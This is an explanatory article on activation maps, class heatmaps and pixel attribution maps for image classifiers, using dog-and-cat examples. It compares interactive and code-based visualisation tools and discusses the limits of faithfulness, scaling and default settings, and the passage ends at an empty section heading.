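# Activation-map tools for image classifiers, and what their pictures can and cannot show

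## Activations, and the three kinds of picture made from them

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". Most of the classifiers relevant here are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one block of numbers into another. The rules a layer applies come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels that people gave to a large collection of photographs. Even when the resulting network is very accurate, its owner can be unable to explain why it labeled a particular picture "dog".

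Activation-map tools address that problem by displaying some of the numbers inside the network. An activation is the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input. Depending on the tool, the picture may be an activation map, a class heatmap or a pixel attribution map. These look alike, particularly once coloured and laid over the photograph, but they are calculated differently and show different things.

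### From pixels to a class score

The *Image classification* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* builds a dogs-versus-cats classifier small enough to follow layer by layer. It has about 1.57 million weights and is trained on 2,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of cats.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog. The program resizes it to 180 × 180 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 97,200 numbers, which it divides by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

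Next comes a convolution. The layer takes a window of 3 × 3 pixels, which holds 27 numbers, multiplies each by its own learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it moves the window along by one pixel and does the same again with the same 27 weights, until it has covered the whole image. A step called ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. One such set of weights is a channel: a single learned detector, which the layer applies at every position. Weights that are positive on one side of a diagonal and negative on the other, for instance, can give a large output at a slanting boundary between light and dark, and nearly nothing on a plain wall. The first layer has 32 channels, and each produces a grid of 178 × 178 activations. (The grid is slightly smaller than the photograph because a 3 × 3 window does not fit around a pixel on the edge.)

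Max pooling then divides each grid into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. This halves the height and width and discards a little information about position, since the output doesn't show which of the four cells held the maximum.

The second convolution works like the first, except that each window covers all 32 grids. Its channels can therefore detect combinations of what the first layer's channels detected. The network repeats this pattern for a total of five convolutions and four poolings.

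| Stage | Output (height × width × channels) | Pixels that can affect one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 180 × 180 × 3 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution 1, ReLU | 178 × 178 × 32 | 3 × 3 |
| Max pooling | 89 × 89 × 32 | 4 × 4 |
| Convolution 2, ReLU | 87 × 87 × 64 | 8 × 8 |
| Max pooling | 43 × 43 × 64 | 10 × 10 |
| Convolution 3, ReLU | 41 × 41 × 128 | 18 × 18 |
| Max pooling | 20 × 20 × 128 | 22 × 22 |
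| Convolution 4, ReLU | 18 × 18 × 256 | 38 × 38 |
| Max pooling | 9 × 9 × 256 | 46 × 46 |
| Convolution 5, ReLU | 7 × 7 × 512 | 78 × 78 |
| Global average pooling | 512 numbers | almost the whole image |
| Final layer | 1 number | almost the whole image |

The last column gives the receptive field, the part of the input image that can affect one cell of an activation map. Each pooling doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, so every later 3 × 3 window widens the receptive field by more. In the last convolutional layer, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart and each depends on a patch 78 pixels wide.

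To make a heatmap, tools usually stretch the small final grid to cover the photograph, so each cell here covers a square about 26 pixels wide. A square over the dog's nose may be bright because of anything in a patch three times as wide, which could include the whole head and some of the sofa. The stretching also produces the smooth edges of the coloured blob.

After the last convolution, global average pooling replaces each of the 512 activation maps with its average. The final layer multiplies each average by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get the class score, or logit. This network has only one logit, and for simplicity we suppose that high values mean "dog". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a score z, converts the score to a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

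Networks with more classes have one score for each. They usually convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes. Using probabilities instead of scores can change the pictures, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others. If the dog score is 3 and the cat score is 1, the probability of "dog" is 88%. If the cat score falls to 0, that probability rises to 95%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores to generate images that represent a class.

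Many of the methods also use the gradient of a class score with respect to an activation or a pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change for a small change in that activation or pixel value. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, computes the gradients for every pixel in a single backward pass through the layers.

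### Three kinds of picture

An activation map is the grid of one channel's activations for one photograph. It shows where the channel responded and how strongly. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* shows the same small network's maps for a photograph of a cat. One channel in the first layer appears to detect diagonal edges.

An activation map is calculated without reference to any class. Suppose a channel that feeds the final layer responds to wire mesh, and the photograph shows a dog in a shelter cage. The channel's map will be bright along the cage whether the final layer gives the channel a positive, negative or near-zero weight for "dog". Averaging all the maps of a layer doesn't single out a class either, because, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains, they carry information about all the classes together.

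A class heatmap is a weighted sum of the activation maps in one layer, with each map weighted by its relevance to a chosen class. CAM, the 2016 method that gave the family its name, takes these weights from the final layer. Grad-CAM, its best-known successor, takes them from average gradients. In principle, a class heatmap can show where the layer's activations counted towards "dog". In the shelter photograph, it would highlight the cage only if the mesh raised the dog score.

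Deep Learning with Python describes making one heatmap for "cat" and another for "dog" from the same photograph. In a single-output network like the one above, evidence for one animal is by construction evidence against the other, so the "cat" heatmap is the "dog" heatmap with its signs reversed before the program discards negative values. A network with separate scores for the two classes can give two different maps.

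A pixel attribution map scores each pixel of the input image. In the version by Simonyan and colleagues, the program computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every colour value in the image, drops the signs, and keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel. They justify this by analogy with a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but its score is approximately linear close to a particular image I, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, and the weights w are the gradients.

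The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly, and these may differ from the pixels the score rests on. *Saliency Maps* describes one such problem, called saturation. As an invented example, let a and b be the activations of two channels, one for a left ear and one for a right ear, and let a later part of the network compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The result is 1 when both ears are in view (a = b = 1) and 0 when neither is (a = b = 0). With both in view, a small change to either activation leaves the result at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map would leave out the ears that produced the answer. Some pixel attribution methods avoid this by comparing the photograph with a reference image, such as a plain grey one, and dividing the difference in score among the pixels, but their result depends on the reference chosen.

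The names used in the literature don't reliably show which kind of picture one has. "Saliency map" and "sensitivity map" are common names for pixel attribution maps, and *Saliency Maps* counts Grad-CAM as a pixel attribution method too, because its output is stretched to the size of the image. It is more useful to ask whether the calculation involved a class, and whether it went back to the pixels or stopped at a layer.

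### Faithfulness

The maps can show these things in principle, but whether a particular map does depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the network used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on heatmap methods and separates faithfulness from localization, which is how well the highlighted region matches a box, an outline or an expert's marking. People easily confuse the two. A heatmap that covers a dog neatly looks like a good explanation, but the close match doesn't establish that the network used that region.

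A faithful map of a bad classifier should look wrong. If a network has learned to recognise dogs by their leads, a faithful heatmap for "dog" highlights the lead. A map that highlighted the animal's face instead would hide the fault. Even after improvements to its training, the small network above reaches only 83.9% accuracy on its test photographs. It gets about one in six wrong, and there is no reason to expect those answers to be based on sensible-looking evidence.

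Good classifiers can produce untidy maps too. In *Cats and Dogs*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues built a classifier without a neural network that told cats from dogs with 94.21% accuracy, using only the output of a cat-face detector and a dog-face detector. A faithful map of that classifier would mark only the face, so it would match the outline of the whole animal badly. Simonyan and colleagues thought their own maps might also capture only the most distinctive part of an object. To get a full outline, they ran a separate program that spread the highlighted region across areas of similar colour. The added area came from the colours in the photograph, so it was not evidence about the network.

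An odd-looking map is therefore hard to interpret. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a dog sitting by a book, which a widely used network called VGG-16 labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two pixel attribution methods highlight the dog and some patches around the book. Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book, which the chapter says "makes no sense at all". Grad-CAM may have misrepresented the network, or something in that area may really have raised the greyhound score. The heatmap alone cannot show which of these happened. *Saliency Maps* concludes that these explanations have no ground truth to compare them with. Testing faithfulness means changing the image or the network and seeing how the score and the map change.

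### Why dogs and cats

Photographs of pets suit this work because almost anyone can tell where the evidence for each class should be, and a picture with both a cat and a dog gives a tool two classes to separate. Large labelled collections of pet photographs also exist.

The best-known cat-and-dog dataset began as a security test. Microsoft Research's Asirra asked website visitors to sort twelve photographs into cats and dogs, which was easy for people but hard for computers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs* reproduces the competition notice, which cites an old informal poll in which experts thought even 60% accuracy would be difficult without a major advance. The photographs came from Petfinder, a site that finds homes for animals, and shelter staff had already labelled more than three million of them. In late 2013 Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, released 25,000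 of the images as Dogs vs. Cats, with 12,500 of each animal in varied poses and settings. Hugging Face distributes a copy with 23,410 images, which leaves out the corrupted files.

Each of those images has only a label. Parkhi and colleagues' Oxford-IIIT Pet set is smaller but much more detailed. It has 7,349 images of 37 breeds, 25 of dogs and 12 of cats, with about 200 for each breed. Every image comes with a box around the head and an outline of the body, so a researcher can measure how much of a heatmap falls on the animal. Parkhi and colleagues chose the subject because it is difficult. Cats and dogs bend into many shapes, and breeds may differ only in small details.

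The outlines are an imperfect yardstick. The annotators threw out photographs in which the pet was not centred, and the pet typically fills nearly half of the frame, since marking every pixel as "pet" already gives a 45% overlap with the true outlines. A fixed blob in the middle of the image, drawn without using a network, would therefore land mostly on the pet.

Many of the ready-made classifiers people load into these tools were trained on ImageNet. The version in common use comes from an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the dataset's size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, in 1,000 classes. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they count 120 breeds in total. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*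 (2021) gives 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs.

More than a tenth of the classes in an ImageNet classifier are kinds of dog, but none is simply "dog", because the organisers did not allow one class to contain another. Someone who wants a "dog" heatmap has to pick a breed or add up the scores of all the breeds, and the two choices can give different pictures.

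## Interactive and static tools for viewing activations

Some tools have a built-in network, which largely determines how they handle a photograph of a pet. An ImageNet classifier labels the photograph with a breed, whereas a network trained on handwritten digits can't classify it meaningfully. Other tools work on whatever classifier the user has, but most require some programming. Several of the best-known tools date from 2015 to 2020, and at least one needs software that few people still use.

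An interactive tool redraws its pictures when the user changes something, such as the photograph or the selected channel. A static tool produces a finished image, usually from a few lines of code.

### Watching a network respond

Yosinski and Lipson's *Playing with Convnets*, a demonstration at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2014, connected a video camera to a trained network so that audience members could watch the activations they caused. The Deep Visualization Toolbox accompanied the paper *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015).

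The toolbox takes a webcam stream or an image file and displays every channel of one layer at once. For the last convolutional layer of the supplied network, it shows 256 greyscale activation maps, each 13 × 13 cells, in a 16 × 16 grid. When the user selects a channel, the program enlarges its map and shows three sets of nine pictures next to it. The first set contains synthetic images that an optimisation procedure has altered step by step until the channel responds strongly. The second contains the patches of training photographs that produced the channel's highest activations, and the third contains versions of those patches that highlight the pixels responsible.

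The supplied network is a close copy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so its classes include breeds of cat and dog. In the paper's main example, the camera image contains a cat, and the two highest-scoring classes are "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". Channel 111 of the last convolutional layer responds strongly to the cat's face.

Users can load their own network if it runs in Caffe, an early deep-learning framework. Activation maps and gradients then work straight away, but the toolbox reads the sets of nine pictures from files that someone has to make beforehand. According to the README, reproduced in the software index Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, searching 1.3 million training images for the top nine of every unit took 40 hours. The code last changed in January 2020, and full use of it requires compiling a modified version of Caffe, which is a lot of work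 in 2026 for someone who only wants to see how a network responds to a dog photograph.

ConvnetViewer is a simpler desktop program. *Convnet Viewer*, by ml4a, describes how the user points a webcam at something or loads an image, then steps through the layers to view their activation maps. The program shows no synthetic images or class heatmaps.

*An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) draws the network itself, with a node for every unit. The user writes a digit on a drawing pad and the nodes change colour, in a two-dimensional or three-dimensional view. The tool runs in a browser, and the German teaching site inf-schule hosts a copy. It accepts only drawings. Nobody offers the same display for pet photographs because it would need too many nodes. Harley's convolutional network has 1,024 input pixels and six channels in its first layer, while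 the small dogs-versus-cats network described earlier has just over a million activations in its first layer alone.

For pet photographs, the easiest tool to start with is probably Airtribe's *How a Machine Learns to See*, which runs a dog-or-cat classifier in the browser on the user's own picture. It shrinks the picture to 150 × 150 pixels and displays activation maps from three depths of the network. It also makes an occlusion map by sliding a small patch across the picture, running the classifier again at each position, and colouring the places where the patch reduced the classifier's confidence most. This map is calculated from the classifier's outputs, not its activations. The classifier was trained on 20,000 labelled photographs and is about 97% accurate on new ones. Visitors can also try images that contain neither animal, including random noise. Because the classifier has only two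 labels, it still outputs "dog" or "cat" for these images, often with high confidence.

### Following the arithmetic

Unlike these programs, CNN Explainer lets a user check where a single number in an activation map came from. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) designed it for students after interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 people who had already studied convolutional networks. An earlier version, which Wang, Das and colleagues (2020) describe in *CNN 101*, had the same basic layout but worked only on a fixed set of images. CNN Explainer also lets users upload a photograph.

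The opening view shows the activation maps of every layer, with lines connecting each map to its input maps. Clicking on a map from a convolutional layer starts an animation in which a 3 × 3 window moves across each input map and the results add up to the output. Another click shows the formula filled in with the nine input values, the nine weights and the sum of their products. Similar views cover ReLU, max pooling and the final softmax step.

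To fit all this on one screen, Wang and colleagues used a very small network, Tiny VGG, with four convolutional layers and 64 × 64 pixel input. It sorts images into ten classes, including pizza, espresso, koala and red panda, and classifies 70.8% of its validation images correctly. It has no class for dogs or cats, so a dog photograph produces genuine activation maps but always gets a wrong label. The program also fits one side of an uploaded photograph to the input size and crops the other around the centre. In a wide photograph with a dog at one end and a cat at the other, it may cut off part of both.

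Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use CNN Explainer for about 50 minutes each. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were above 6 for everything except ease of understanding. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what the students had learned, so the ratings mainly show that they liked the tool. The CNN 101 paper had proposed a stronger study, in which students would be randomly assigned to the tool or to textbooks and videos and take a quiz before and after. The CNN Explainer paper still lists quantitative evaluation as future work.

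CNN Explainer leaves out backpropagation, so it can't show how a program computes the gradients used in many class heatmaps. *NeuroViz* (2026), a newer teaching tool, shows both the forward and the backward pass. Its reference list gives a July 2025 access date for CNN Explainer, which was therefore still online five years after its release. CNN Explainer does all its computation in the visitor's browser, so it doesn't depend on a server to run the network.

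### Exploring what a layer has learned

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1. A channel's number means nothing to a reader, so the diagrams replace it with a synthetic image that strongly activates the channel. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the most active channels appear as pictures that resemble floppy ears, a snout and fur.

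When the user hovers over one of these pictures, the program overlays the channel's activation map on the photograph and lists the classes that the channel supports. It estimates this support by multiplying an activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. If the activation is 2 and the gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5, the estimated contribution is 1. Clicking on a channel leads to the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it contributed to.

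A layer can have hundreds of channels, too many to inspect one at a time. Olah and colleagues therefore use non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds sets of channels and positions that tend to be active together, and display a handful of these groups instead. The program calculates new groups for every photograph. A group that covers a dog's head in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the groups don't help in comparing photographs. The researchers chose the photographs in the published diagrams, but programmers can use notebooks with the code to try other models.

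An activation atlas maps a network's activations across many photographs. The program runs a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each one, records the activations of all channels at one random position. It arranges these lists of numbers on a plane so that similar lists are close together, divides the plane into cells, and makes a synthetic image from the average activations in each cell. In the resulting map, animal heads appear in one region, with fur below them and then legs and feet. Users can browse the atlas by layer and by class, but they can't add their own photographs, and its content depends on the million photographs used to make it.

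OpenAI's Microscope, released in April 2020, is a reference work for single units. The launch post describes its coverage as eight "model organisms" in one paragraph and nine vision models in another. For each unit, Microscope shows synthetic images, the dataset photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and plots of its response to families of artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). Every unit has its own link, so if a researcher writes that channel 447 of layer 4c detects cars and combines a wheel detector with a window detector, readers can open all three and judge the claim. OpenAI computed the pictures in advance because a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, so visitors can't add their own photographs or models.

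It is unclear whether Microscope still runs in 2026, but independent sites offer similar material for InceptionV1. On one site, the page for the first channel, *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows a synthetic image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the channel most, each with a crop of the region responsible. The site describes these pictures as evidence, "not definitive semantic labels". Shin's playground, in *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units of the same network.

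### Making pictures from code

People examining a classifier they trained themselves will probably need a code library. Deep Learning with Python includes examples of both activation maps and class heatmaps for Keras, a widely used programming interface for neural networks. Johnson and Larson have adapted these examples into a lecture notebook. The code is short enough to read in full, so the user can see every choice behind a picture.

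The most complete library for class heatmaps is pytorch-grad-cam, which Jacob Gildenblat and other contributors maintain for the deep-learning framework PyTorch. Its PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists 19 methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The user supplies a network, one or more layers, a photograph and a class number, such as 281 for "tabby cat". The page's main example shows separate heatmaps for "pug" and "tabby cat" made from one picture of both animals. The library also works with object detectors and has built-in measures for testing whether a heatmap is trustworthy. Version 1.5.7 draws on a paper from May 2026, and OpenTrain, which tracks code for research papers, recorded a change to the library on June 14, 2026. TorchCAM is a similar library with fewer additional features. It needs Python 3.9 or later, according to its GitHub page, and its last recorded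 change was on June 3.

Captum, also for PyTorch, handles text as well as images. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* recommends it mainly to model developers and to researchers who work on explanation methods. A PyTorch tutorial demonstrates Captum Insights, an add-on that puts ready-made visualisations into an interactive panel. piwheels' *captum* dates version 0.9.0 to April 17, 2026.

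The choice of tools is poorer for TensorFlow, another deep-learning framework, which Keras can run on. The quickstart in PyPI's *Interpretability Callbacks for Tensorflow 2.0* shows how tf-explain makes a Grad-CAM picture for the tabby cat class in a few lines of code. Unusually, tf-explain can also run during training and save a new heatmap after each pass through the data. Theodo suggests that checking the first three passes may save hours spent on a training run that has already gone wrong. However, the newest version in Sicara's *Releases* added automatic tests only up to TensorFlow 2.6, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to June 2024. An alternative, tf-keras-vis, was last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' record from that summer. Users of a recent TensorFlow version should expect to fix some things themselves with either library.

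Grad-CAM is also available in ELI5 and OmniXAI, two general Python libraries for explaining models, and as a function in MATLAB.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. These divide the image into square patches and keep a list of activations for each patch, plus one extra list, the class token, that gathers information about the whole image. To turn these lists into activation maps in the usual format, a pytorch-grad-cam user adds a short function that drops the class token and arranges the remaining lists in rows and columns to match the patches. The heatmap methods then work much as they do on a convolutional network.

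Activation maps from a standard vision transformer need more careful reading than those from the small convolutional classifier. A cell in the convolutional classifier has a limited receptive field, whereas every patch in the transformer can take in information from every other patch from the first layer onwards. A bright cell over the dog's nose in the transformer's map may therefore reflect something at the far edge of the picture.

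*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that gives access to the activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers. Researchers can use it to switch off parts of a network and see what changes. It also displays attention patterns, which show which image patches use information from which others. Its logit lens view feeds activations from an early layer directly into the final step, to show what the output would be if the network stopped at that layer.

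Prisma also includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders to help with units that respond to several unrelated things. These are small add-on networks that rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the autoencoders turn 768 activations into 49,152 features, which are each meant to have a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues found that about 500 or more features are active for a single patch in one version of CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per word or word fragment in the language model GPT-2 Small. A user who asks what the model detects in one patch of a dog's ear may get a list of several hundred items. Autoencoders that allow only 64 or 128 active features still had some with mixed meanings.

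CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so pytorch-grad-cam makes a heatmap for how well the photograph matches a phrase such as "a dog". The user therefore doesn't have to choose among ImageNet's dog breeds.

### The tools side by side

| Tool | What it displays | Networks | Own photo? | Own network? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Visualization Toolbox | All maps of a layer, live; example images for each channel | Close copy of AlexNet | Yes, or webcam | Yes, in Caffe | Last changed January 2020 |
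| ConvnetViewer | Activation maps, layer by layer | Trained convolutional network | Yes, or webcam | Not a listed feature | Unclear |
| Harley's display | Every unit as a node | Handwritten digits | Drawings only | No | Online |
| Airtribe's demonstration | Maps at three depths; occlusion map | Dog or cat | Yes | No | Online |
| CNN Explainer | All activation maps, with the arithmetic | Tiny VGG, ten classes | Yes | By editing the code | Online in July 2025 |
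| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Channels as pictures; their maps and contributions | GoogLeNet | With code | With code | Online |
| Activation atlas | Averages over a million photographs | InceptionV1 | No | No | Online |
| OpenAI Microscope | Example images for each unit | Eight or nine vision models | No | No | Unclear |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Class heatmaps, 19 methods | PyTorch, including transformers | Yes | Yes | Changed June 2026 |
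| TorchCAM | Class heatmaps | PyTorch | Yes | Yes | Changed June 2026 |
| Captum | Attributions for images and text | PyTorch | Yes | Yes | New version April 2026 |
| tf-explain | Heatmaps, also during training | TensorFlow 2 | Yes | Yes | Last change found: June 2024 |
| tf-keras-vis | Heatmaps and synthetic images | Keras | Yes | Yes | Last change found: March 2025 |
| Prisma | Activations, attention, sparse features | More than 75 transformers | Yes | Supported types | Released 2025 |

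Airtribe's page suits a first look at a pet photograph because it needs no installation. For your own classifier, pytorch-grad-cam is the safest choice in PyTorch, and the Keras textbook code is a reasonable one in TensorFlow.

### What changing the input adds

The main advantage of an interactive tool is that users can try inputs nobody thought of in advance. In the Deep Visualization Toolbox, the nine training photographs that most strongly activate channel 2 of the last convolutional layer all show dog faces, but when Yosinski and colleagues ran the network on another scene, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Anyone who saw only the nine photographs would call it a dog-face detector. Similarly, the top nine pictures for channel 151 are all human faces, yet the channel also responds to the faces of cats and lions, and it keeps responding as a person in front of the camera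 moves or the light changes.

Live video can also show how stable a classifier's predictions are. Yosinski and colleagues expected low, steady probabilities when the webcam view contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The probabilities were low, but they fluctuated, often because of camera noise alone. The last three layers were similarly unstable, while earlier layers were much steadier. A single saved picture would not have shown this instability. If the top label changes from one frame to the next, a heatmap for that label explains a result that may not hold in the next frame.

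The students in the CNN Explainer study used the upload button to run their own experiments. One looked for difficult images and found a pizza with bell peppers on it. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2, and the student guessed that a red dot was responsible for the ladybug score. This is plausible, and could easily be tested by painting over the dot and uploading the picture again. Without such a test, exploring a network live mostly suggests explanations rather than confirming them. For example, moving a dog closer to a webcam changes its size, its position, the lighting and how much of the sofa is visible, so the user can't tell which of these made an activation rise.

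Static tools are better for that kind of comparison. A script can make the same edit to 500 photographs, use the same layer and colours each time, and report the average change in the score. Other people can then rerun it. Someone who uses a webcam tool for ten minutes usually sees a few striking responses and keeps no record of the dull ones.

### What the defaults and examples hide

Every picture depends on choices that the user may not know about, such as which layer to use. For ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, the pytorch-grad-cam instructions on PyPI suggest the last block of layers. They say that a user who isn't sure which layer "will perform best" can list several, and the program will average the heatmaps, but they don't define "best". Someone who tries four layers and keeps the heatmap that most closely fits a dog in the photo has selected it for how well it locates the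 dog, and it may be no more faithful to the classifier than the others.

Scaling can mislead even more. Many programs stretch each heatmap so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. Suppose the highest value in a heatmap for "dog" is 12 for a photograph of a dog and 0.3 for a photograph of an empty sofa. After stretching, both heatmaps have a vivid centre, although the sofa picture contains hardly any evidence for "dog". The same problem arises when layers are scaled separately. CNN Explainer handles this unusually well by displaying a colour legend and letting the user choose whether layers share a scale. Olah and colleagues had a related problem with their grids of synthetic images, which showed what the network detected at each position but not how strongly, so they drew the images larger where activations were higher.

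Colours have no standard meaning either. In CNN Explainer, red marks negative activations, white zero and blue positive ones. In the rainbow palette common in heatmap overlays, red is the highest value and blue the lowest. A student who moves from one to the other without checking the legend will mistake high values for low ones and low values for high ones.

Two smoothing options in pytorch-grad-cam improve the look of a heatmap. One averages the heatmaps for six versions of the photograph: the original and its mirror image, each at three levels of brightness. The other keeps only the strongest pattern in the weighted activations. The package's PyPI page recommends both to reduce noise and to make the heatmap "fit better on the objects". Averaging can remove real noise, but if a classifier relies mostly on a dog's face and a little on its lead, keeping only the strongest pattern might erase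 the lead from the heatmap.

EigenCAM, in the same library, doesn't use the class. It shows the strongest pattern in a layer's activations, and the library's description is "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". For a photograph of a pug and a tabby, it would give the same picture whether the user asked about the dog or the cat. By the definitions used here, that picture is a summary of activation maps, but the library draws it in the same colours as a class heatmap.

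GoogLeNet's max pooling layers produce noisy gradients with a checkerboard pattern. For the diagrams in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues cancelled this pattern by replacing the true gradient of max pooling with a smoother one, as they explain in a note. This is a sensible way to make the diagrams legible, but the maps of where the evidence lies are therefore calculated slightly differently than they would be with the network's own gradients.

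The choice of examples also affects what these tools show. Wang and colleagues picked CNN Explainer's ten classes by hand, and its ready-made photographs come from those classes. Olah and colleagues used GoogLeNet because its units seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they didn't know why. Even in GoogLeNet, they found many units without a clear meaning, including some that respond to a mixture such as cats and cars. People who go from the floppy-ear detectors in that article to their own classifier can expect to find more of these unclear units.

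## Showing raw layer activations and naming what a channel detects

A program can display a layer's activations by running a photograph through the network and turning the resulting numbers into colours. François Chollet's textbook Deep Learning with Python does this for every layer of its small dogs-versus-cats network, using one photograph of a cat. Anyone who knows some Python can repeat this in a few minutes, but it takes far more work to establish that a channel which lights up on the cat's ear is an ear detector.

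### From one photograph to 1,472 maps

A Keras model normally returns only its final output, so the textbook's code defines a second model that takes the same input and returns the outputs of all nine convolution and pooling layers. The second model shares the first one's weights, so it needs no training. For the cat photograph, the first output is an array of shape (1, 178, 178, 32), which means one photograph, 178 rows, 178 columns and 32 channels. The output of the last convolution has the shape (1, 7, 7, 512).

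The five convolutions together produce 992 activation maps. The four pooling layers add 480 more, which are shrunken copies of the preceding convolution's maps.

The code then arranges each layer's maps in rows of 16, so the first layer fills two rows and the last fills 32. It draws every map about an inch wide, so a 7 × 7 map takes up as much room as a 178 × 178 one and looks like a coarse grid of coloured squares.

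A channel's number identifies it only within one saved network. Chollet notes that training doesn't produce the same channels every time, so the diagonal-edge detector in the first layer of the book's network may have a different number in a network the reader trains, or may not appear there at all.

In the first edition, the user divides the pixel values by 255 before running the network, while the current network has a layer that does this itself. Readers who mix code from the two editions can therefore divide twice, which gives the network an almost black photograph. The mistake is hard to spot because the maps can still come out in vivid colours, owing to how the code scales them.

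### Scaling each channel separately

Activations have no fixed upper limit, so the code must convert them to a range of 0 to 255 before drawing them. For each map, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values vary), multiplies by 64 and adds 128. It then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. The map's average activation gets the middle colour, and anything at least two standard deviations above average gets the brightest.

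Here are four invented channels with four cells each. The last column shows the same activations on a shared scale, where 8 is the brightest value.

| Channel | Activations | After separate scaling | On a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 91, 91, 91, 238 | 0, 0, 0, 255 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.08 | 91, 91, 91, 238 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7.08 | 91, 91, 91, 238 | 223, 223, 223, 225 |
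| D | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 17, 164, 164, 164 | 0, 127, 127, 127 |

Channel B's activations are a hundred times weaker than channel A's, but their pictures are identical. Channel C is strongly active everywhere, but its picture is also the same because subtracting the mean removes the activation shared by all its cells. The colour for zero activation also varies between channels, with a value of 91 in channel A and 17 in channel D.

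Separate scaling is useful because channel B is almost black on the shared scale, and nobody could see where it responded. A sensible compromise is to keep the separate scaling and print each map's highest activation next to it.

A channel whose printed activation reaches 8 does not necessarily affect the network's output more than one that reaches 0.08. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights and the constant of one channel by 10, then divides by 10 every weight that the next layer applies to that channel. The channel's activations become ten times larger, but the output stays the same. Comparing a channel's activations across photographs is more informative than comparing them with another channel's.

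Blank channels need separate treatment because their standard deviation is zero, and dividing by it gives an invalid value. The first-edition notebook of Deep Learning with Python does this and triggers a warning. The current Python code leaves these maps at zero, the darkest colour in the palette, and the R version draws them in grey.

### What the textbook reads from the grid

Chollet describes the first layer in the finished grid as a collection of edge detectors whose maps keep almost all the information in the photograph. He writes that deeper maps are more abstract and harder to interpret by eye, and begin to encode concepts such as "cat ear" and "cat eye". He also notes that more channels are blank in deeper layers.

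The first observation is plausible because the early maps still look like the cat. The maps also support part of the second, since the later ones are visibly coarse and hard to read. But the claim that some channels detect an ear or an eye is an interpretation, and Deep Learning with Python doesn't give those channels' numbers or describe a test of them.

The same passage's claim that higher layers carry more and more information about the class can't be literally true. The network calculates each layer from the one before, so a later layer can't contain information about "cat" that was missing earlier. But the share of the remaining information that concerns the class can increase, and a simple final layer may be able to use it more easily.

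A channel's map can be blank because its pattern isn't in the photograph, which is the book's explanation, because the pattern is present but too faint to produce a positive result, or because the channel is dead, meaning that it never responds to anything. Running a few hundred varied photographs through the network would expose most dead channels. The current edition says that all the first layer's filters respond to the cat, while *Advanced deep learning for computer vision*, the corresponding chapter of the second edition, says "almost all".

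Chollet calls the growing abstraction a universal characteristic of deep networks, but one network and one image of a cat are weak evidence for that. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give better evidence for the general trend in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They compared the channels of a scene classifier with 1,825 visual concepts. In the last convolutional layer, they found channels that matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

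### From a bright ear to an "ear detector"

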